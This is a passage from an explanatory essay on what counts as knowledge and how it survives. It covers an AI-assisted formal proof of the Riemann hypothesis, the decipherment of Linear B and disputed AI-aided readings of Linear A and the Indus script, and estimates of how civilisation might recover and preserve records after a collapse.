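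The number theorist Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, set out to explain the argument in the language of classical number theory. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a working guide that had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 a day later. He wrote it with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers and two other estimates, which it proves from published theorems. It reduces the upper bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and it identifies what it takes from the Lean code.

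On 2 December the mathematician Olga Holtz posted a much shorter account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026). It builds on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work, but states that it does not derive the arithmetic bound on the primes on which the argument depends. Rubinstein and Holtz can both explain how the hypothesis follows from that bound, which is the easier part of the proof, but they still rely on the computer for the bound itself.

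Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

### What mathematicians know now

Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. They have excellent reasons to believe it, can use it, and can repeat the check. By Bird's standard, science knows it too, since the result is on the public record and has passed a stricter test than refereeing.

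Habgood-Coote and Tanswell could say that group theorists together knew the proof of the classification, because each part had somebody who understood it. Something similar may be true of much of Alpöge's proof. According to Jay, the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories that Lean's library did not yet have. Specialists presumably understand those theories, or at least the versions they learned from one another. But the final argument is still more than a million of the 17.4 million lines, and Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Even if each theory had an expert who understood it, the experts would not yet know why combining the theories in this way gives the bound.

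Claude may understand the proof. It suggested the chain of theta lifts and helped Sernau's team shorten the proof more than two-hundredfold, and a person who did both would probably deserve to be called an expert. But people had not yet got an explanation from Claude that they could follow all the way through. Rubinstein also had Claude's help, and his guide still left thirteen hypotheses to prove.

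For now, then, mathematicians collectively know that the theorem is true but don't collectively understand why. They are somewhat like the Tukanoan women, who could rely on their manioc without knowing about the cyanide. But mathematicians have every step of the reasoning in a file, and people trained to read it have already begun. The proof is also a record that has yet to be understood, but its readers are alive, know what they are looking for, and can ask the author questions.

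The record may be less durable than it looks. The exported proof is a file of about 61 gigabytes. On the day of its release, Sutherland found that one of the checkers supplied with a newer version of Lean could not read it, because the proof used a slightly older version. He solved this by building the checker with the older version, which was easy because both versions could still be downloaded. If the file outlasted the software, a reader would have to reconstruct Lean before checking the proof.

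## Linear B and whether knowledge would survive a collapse

Around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost the ability to read and write. For about 250 years, clerks in the palaces of Crete and mainland Greece had kept accounts on clay tablets in a script scholars call Linear B. Then most of the remaining palaces burned, the script disappeared with them, and nobody read it again until 1952.

The tablets list sheep, wool, chariot wheels, workers and their rations. Scholars have distinguished the handwriting of 66 scribes at Knossos in Crete and 45 at Pylos in south-western Greece. As far as anyone can tell, the Greeks used Linear B for little besides palace business, so when the palaces fell, the few people who could write had no accounts to keep and little reason to teach anyone. Farming, pottery and the Greek language, which did not depend on the palaces, survived. The tablets were buried, so later Greeks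 could not learn from them. By the eighth century BC, Greeks were writing again, in an alphabet they had adapted from the Phoenicians.

The clerks had dried their tablets without firing them, so the clay would normally have crumbled or been reused, but the fires that destroyed the palaces baked it hard. At Thebes, some tablets were still damp when the fire reached them. Most of what survives is therefore accounts that nobody had meant to keep, from the last few months of a palace's existence.

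### Sorting signs without knowing their sounds

The British archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging at Knossos in 1900 and found thousands of tablets. *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1970) describes one on which Evans noticed two horses' heads without manes, each after the same two-sign word. Scholars could already read a later script from Cyprus, and similar signs in that script gave *po-lo*. The Greek for "foal" is *polos*, but Evans was convinced that the tablets' language was not Greek and rejected the reading.

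Others first chose a language and then looked for its words in the tablets. One of them turned a tablet upside down and read palace inventories as poems. Around 1950 the German scholar Ernst Sittig assumed that the language was related to one from Cyprus, and matched signs partly by how often they occurred. Only three of the fourteen identifications he considered certain were right.

Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, refused to guess at the language or the sounds, but some things could be inferred without knowing either. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* explains that 87 signs are too many for an alphabet and too few for a script with a sign for every word, so each probably stood for a syllable. Pictures of horses, people and pots, followed by numerals, showed what many tablets were about. Kober found that the word before a total had one form in lists of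 men and another in lists of women, which suggested that the language had genders.

Kober then compared words that differed only in their endings. In Italian, "good" is *buono* for a man and *buona* for a woman, or *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na* in syllables. A reader who could not pronounce the final signs of these two words could still infer that they probably began with the same consonant. By 1948 Kober, who at first had only about 200 published inscriptions to study, had worked out such relationships among ten signs. She died in 1950, aged 43. Others could build on her published results, but these left out much of her method. Davis and Bronzo, in *Deciphering Kober's Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B*, write that for more than 70 years nobody could describe exactly how she had made her discovery, until they reconstructed her method from her archive.

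Meanwhile Emmett Bennett, an American who was editing the tablets from Pylos, worked out which marks were different signs and which were the same sign in different handwriting. Until then, nobody could count the signs reliably.

### Two place names

Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended Kober's work into a grid. Signs in the same row shared a consonant and signs in the same column shared a vowel, though he did not know which consonants or vowels they were. According to *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (Nash, 2024), Ventris had placed 48 signs by February 1952, only seven of them wrongly. A grid of twelve consonants and five vowels has room for 60 signs but only 17 unknown sounds. Identifying one sign gives the consonant for its whole row and the vowel for its whole column.

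Ventris began with a sign that appeared mostly at the start of words. In a syllabic script, signs for a vowel alone usually appear there, so he guessed that it was *a*. Resemblances to the Cypriot script suggested which row of his grid had the consonant *n* and which column had the vowel *i*, and therefore which sign was *ni*.

Ventris then looked for Cretan place names, since towns often keep their names for thousands of years. Amnisos was the port of Knossos, and a script that could not write *m* and *n* together might spell it *a-mi-ni-so*. A common word on the Knossos tablets began with the sign he had taken to be *a* and had *ni* as its third sign. Its second sign was in the *i* column, as *mi* should be. If the word was Amnisos, Ventris also had the *m* row and the sign for *so*. Another word ended in *so*, and in the grid its other two signs shared the vowel *o*, with the middle one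 in the *n* row. It therefore read *?o-no-so*, which had to be Knossos. Ventris now had four consonants and three vowels, enough to read twelve signs of the grid.

Some of the word groups that Kober had found now made sense too. One group was *a-mi-ni-so*, *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*, which mean Amnisos, a man of Amnisos and a woman of Amnisos. PRI (2013) compares them to "Brooklyn" and "Brooklynite".

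These names did not show that the language was Greek, because a town can keep its name when its people change their language, as London did. But in 1927 the scholar A. E. Cowley had noticed two words in lists of women that seemed to mean "boys" and "girls". With Ventris's sound values, these words read *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, which are close to the later Greek *kouros* and *kore*. Ventris had believed since his teens that the language was related to Etruscan, and on 1 June he called the idea that it was Greek "a frivolous digression". A month later he announced on BBC radio that the tablets were in Greek.

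The best test of Ventris's decipherment was a tablet from Pylos that he had not seen when he worked out the signs' sound values. Those values gave its first word as *ti-ri-po-de*, Greek for "two tripods", and the entry ended with a picture of a three-legged pot and the numeral 2. Judson notes in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* that the sounds of nearly a sixth of the signs are still uncertain or unknown, mostly because so few examples of them survive.

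Ventris could have built the same grid for a lost language, and place names might still have given him the sounds. He could then have read the tablets aloud but understood little beyond the names, numbers and pictures. He understood more because generations of people who did not know the tablets existed had kept speaking Greek and teaching Homer, and because scholars such as John Chadwick, who soon joined him, knew how the language had changed.

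### Linear A

Linear B was adapted from Linear A, an older script that the Minoans of Crete used from about 1800 to 1450 BC. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) reports that the two scripts share 60 syllable signs. Scholars can therefore roughly pronounce much of Linear A. They can also tell that *ku-ro* means "total", because the number after it is often the sum of the numbers above. But they do not know the language, and nobody has found a Linear A text with a translation beside it.

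In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed that Linear A recorded a Semitic language related to Hebrew. He began with a word in a series of prayers that he took to mean "dwell", and used an AI coding tool to search the surviving texts. He proposed sounds for 40 signs and meanings for 408 words. AI Clambake, whose writer knows Di Mino socially, reported that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. It was still under review in August, according to *Cracking the code* (Adkins, 2026). On 2 December, an Arkeonews article on another undeciphered Cretan text still described Minoan as a lost language (Altuntaş, 2026).

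Di Mino may turn out to be right, but it is very hard to know from the texts. Adkins estimates that about 7,500 characters of Linear A survive, so Di Mino's dictionary has an entry for every 18 characters. Adkins points out that with so little material, almost any hypothesis will produce some matches.

The same problem arose in November with the script of the Indus civilisation, whose inscriptions are typically about five signs long. Siva Raj, a data scientist, asked the AI model Claude to imitate the method that worked for Linear B, and concluded that the language was an early form of Tamil. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that a critic, Harsha Garlapati, then ran Japanese through Raj's code and found that it could also produce a Japanese "reading" of a seal. Ventris's method depended on thousands of tablets and an outside check, and the Indus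 seals provide neither.

Readers can recover knowledge from a record only if enough of it survives for them to find patterns and something connects it with a language they already know. They also need a way to reject a wrong reading, such as checking it against a tablet that wasn't used to work it out. Even then, they recover only what somebody wrote down. Ventris found the Greek words for "potter" and "bronzesmith" on the tablets, but nobody could learn to cast bronze from a list of bronzesmiths.

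### The case that survivors could rebuild

A global catastrophe today would leave far more behind than the palace fires did. The philosophers Toby Ord (*The Precipice*, 2020) and William MacAskill (*What We Owe the Future*, 2022) think survivors would probably rebuild civilisation even after a disaster that killed most people. Ord points out that isolated peoples have founded civilisations at least seven times. Survivors would also have crops and farm animals that took thousands of years to breed, and iron they could reforge without finding ore.

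Rodriguez (2022) gives the most detailed version of the argument in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*. She counts 2.6 million libraries in the world. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Unlike Linear B texts, most of their books are in languages with millions of speakers, some of whom would almost certainly survive.

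Survivors would also know what is possible. Rodriguez draws on *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilisation by Lewis Dartnell, who supervised her research. People took most of history to discover how to generate electricity, but someone who has read that spinning a magnet inside a coil of wire produces it can start experimenting the same day. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car parts. Old objects can also save time. The first precise metal screw took two or three centuries of small improvements to make, but survivors could take one from an abandoned workshop and use it to cut others.

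Some specialists would survive too. If a catastrophe killed 99% of people at random, a skill that 1,000 people had would have about ten surviving practitioners, and the chance that none survived would be about one in 23,000. A skill that only 100 people had would have a 37% chance of disappearing.

### Putting numbers on recovery

Rodriguez tried to estimate how long it would take to industrialise again if survivors fell back to hunting and gathering and everyone who remembered the old world had died. She assumed that farming would return within years if the climate allowed it. For her best guess, she assumed an average of 10,000 years between farming and industry. She then guessed how much different factors would speed up or slow down industrialisation the second time.

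| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover materials, less depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge, mainly in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Larger and healthier population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the low guesses gives 2.7, and multiplying the high ones gives 90. Dividing 10,000 years by these gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. She also considered that the Industrial Revolution might have been a lucky accident that would usually take about 90,000 years. In that case, recovery would take 1,000 to 33,000 years.

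To estimate the chance that people would recover before they died out, Rodriguez used the long survival of the genus *Homo*, which implies a natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. If recovery and extinction both happen at random, after average waits of T and E years, recovery comes first with probability E/(E + T). With T at 33,000 and E at 870,000, this is 96%, just below her range of 97% to 99.99%. When she used a risk of one in 14,000 a year, the upper limit implied by the shorter history of our own species, the chance of recovery fell as low as 32%. Both extinction risks are natural rates for people on an undamaged planet.

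The result depends mostly on Rodriguez's guess of a five-to-tenfold speed-up from institutions, which she calls very speculative. Without it, her best guess would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. She thought that books would at most double the speed, while Popper, in his story of the surviving libraries, expected them to save many thousands of years. Part of the difference may come from how Rodriguez classified the scientific method, since survivors could learn about it from books but she counted it among the institutions.

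Rodriguez posted the work as an outdated draft and warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She had come to think long stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years. She wrote the draft with guidance from MacAskill and Dartnell, so her optimism is not independent support for theirs. There has been only one Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say with much confidence how soon another would follow a collapse.

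### Coal, chains of specialists and short recipes

People have already burned much of the coal that is easiest to reach, and MacAskill thinks this is a reason to leave some in the ground. Rodriguez replies that one surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. But that mine relies on enormous machines, so its output doesn't show how much coal survivors could dig with simple tools and transport to where they lived. Charcoal burns hotter than coal and is renewable, but making it takes a lot of forest. Rodriguez does not think shortages would prevent one recovery, though she is less sure about several in a row.

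Specialisation is probably a bigger difficulty. Suppose a technology needs 20 separate skills, each known to 100 people, and 99% of people die at random. The chance that at least one person with a given skill survives is about 63.4%, so the chance that all 20 skills survive is 0.634²⁰, or about one in 9,000. Even then, the survivors might be on different continents. People with related skills could fill some of the gaps, but specialists in the same field often work in the same few cities, so a single disaster could kill nearly all of them.

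Rodriguez accepts that tacit knowledge would be hard to recover from books, particularly in medicine and science, but thinks that the knowledge most useful for survival is easier to write down. This is true of some of it. Instructions for treating a dehydrated child with clean water, sugar and salt in the right proportions would fit on a postcard, but surgery is harder to write down. Small groups of survivors might also have too few learners to keep up the harder skills, as Henrich argued about Tasmania.

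The loss of Roman concrete suggests that books may not be enough to preserve a skill. Rodriguez writes that people mostly lost the ability to build with concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing, and suggests that modern survivors would do better because they would have books. But the Roman architect Vitruvius had described how to mix lime with volcanic ash, and his text survived.

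### Web pages and nickel discs

Many records now exist only as digital files. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported in *When Online Content Disappears* that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer available at their addresses ten years later. At a steady rate, that would be a little under 5% a year, but the losses seem to be faster at first, because 8% of the pages from 2023 had gone by October of that year. Pew also found that 54% of Wikipedia articles had at least one dead link among their references.

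Pew's figures overstate the loss of content, because a page missing from its original address may survive in an archive or have moved elsewhere. But these pages disappeared while the electricity was on and people were being paid to run the websites. After a collapse, a reader would need a working disk, a machine to run it, power and the right software before they could try to understand the language. A fire like the one that preserved the tablets at Pylos would preserve nothing in a data centre.

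People have occasionally tried to prepare records for such a reader. Rodriguez quotes Ord's account of James Conant, the president of Harvard, who saw the first atomic explosion in 1945 and briefly feared that it had set the atmosphere on fire. After the war, Conant asked the university's librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming the most important books and burying perhaps ten copies around the country. Metcalf calculated that this would mean microfilming 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the plan, partly because news of it might cause panic and partly because they expected libraries in smaller university towns to survive.

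Some later archives include help for readers who may not know the language or the technology. In 2020 the software company GitHub put 21 terabytes of code on 186 reels of film in a disused mine on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. Only a computer can read most of it, but the archive also includes a guide that people can read with a magnifying glass. The Long Now Foundation in San Francisco has made a nickel disc with thousands of tiny pages about some 1,500 languages, including the same passages in many of them. Anyone with a good microscope who knew one of these languages could begin to learn the others, help that readers of Linear A lack.

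### Who would correct the mistakes

Survivors who had both books and skills would still have to decide which to trust. A large medical library contains one book that recommends lemon juice for scurvy and another that recommends bleeding. Before the collapse, universities, journals and laboratories had resolved many such conflicts for readers. Afterwards, readers would have to test the remedies themselves, and if they were short of food, they might not be able to spare anyone to do it.

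Such institutions also mattered to the decipherment. By 1952 scholars had seen many confident readings of Cretan scripts, and they had good reason to doubt another from Ventris, an architect. But he had circulated his working notes among specialists, who could see how he had reached each sign's value, and the tablet from Pylos gave them a way to test his reading. A lone survivor with a gift for languages might have produced either Ventris's reading or Sittig's, and been equally sure of either.

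Rodriguez thinks institutions and values often outlast tools, and points out that modern Western politics still resembles Rome's. The Greek evidence is less encouraging. Potters and farmers carried on after the palaces fell, but the palace administration disappeared. The word for its ruler, *wanax*, survived mainly in poetry and prayer, and the Greeks later called their kings *basileus*, which on the tablets is the title of a minor local official. The Greeks could also learn from foreign neighbours who still wrote, which might not be possible after a worldwide catastrophe.
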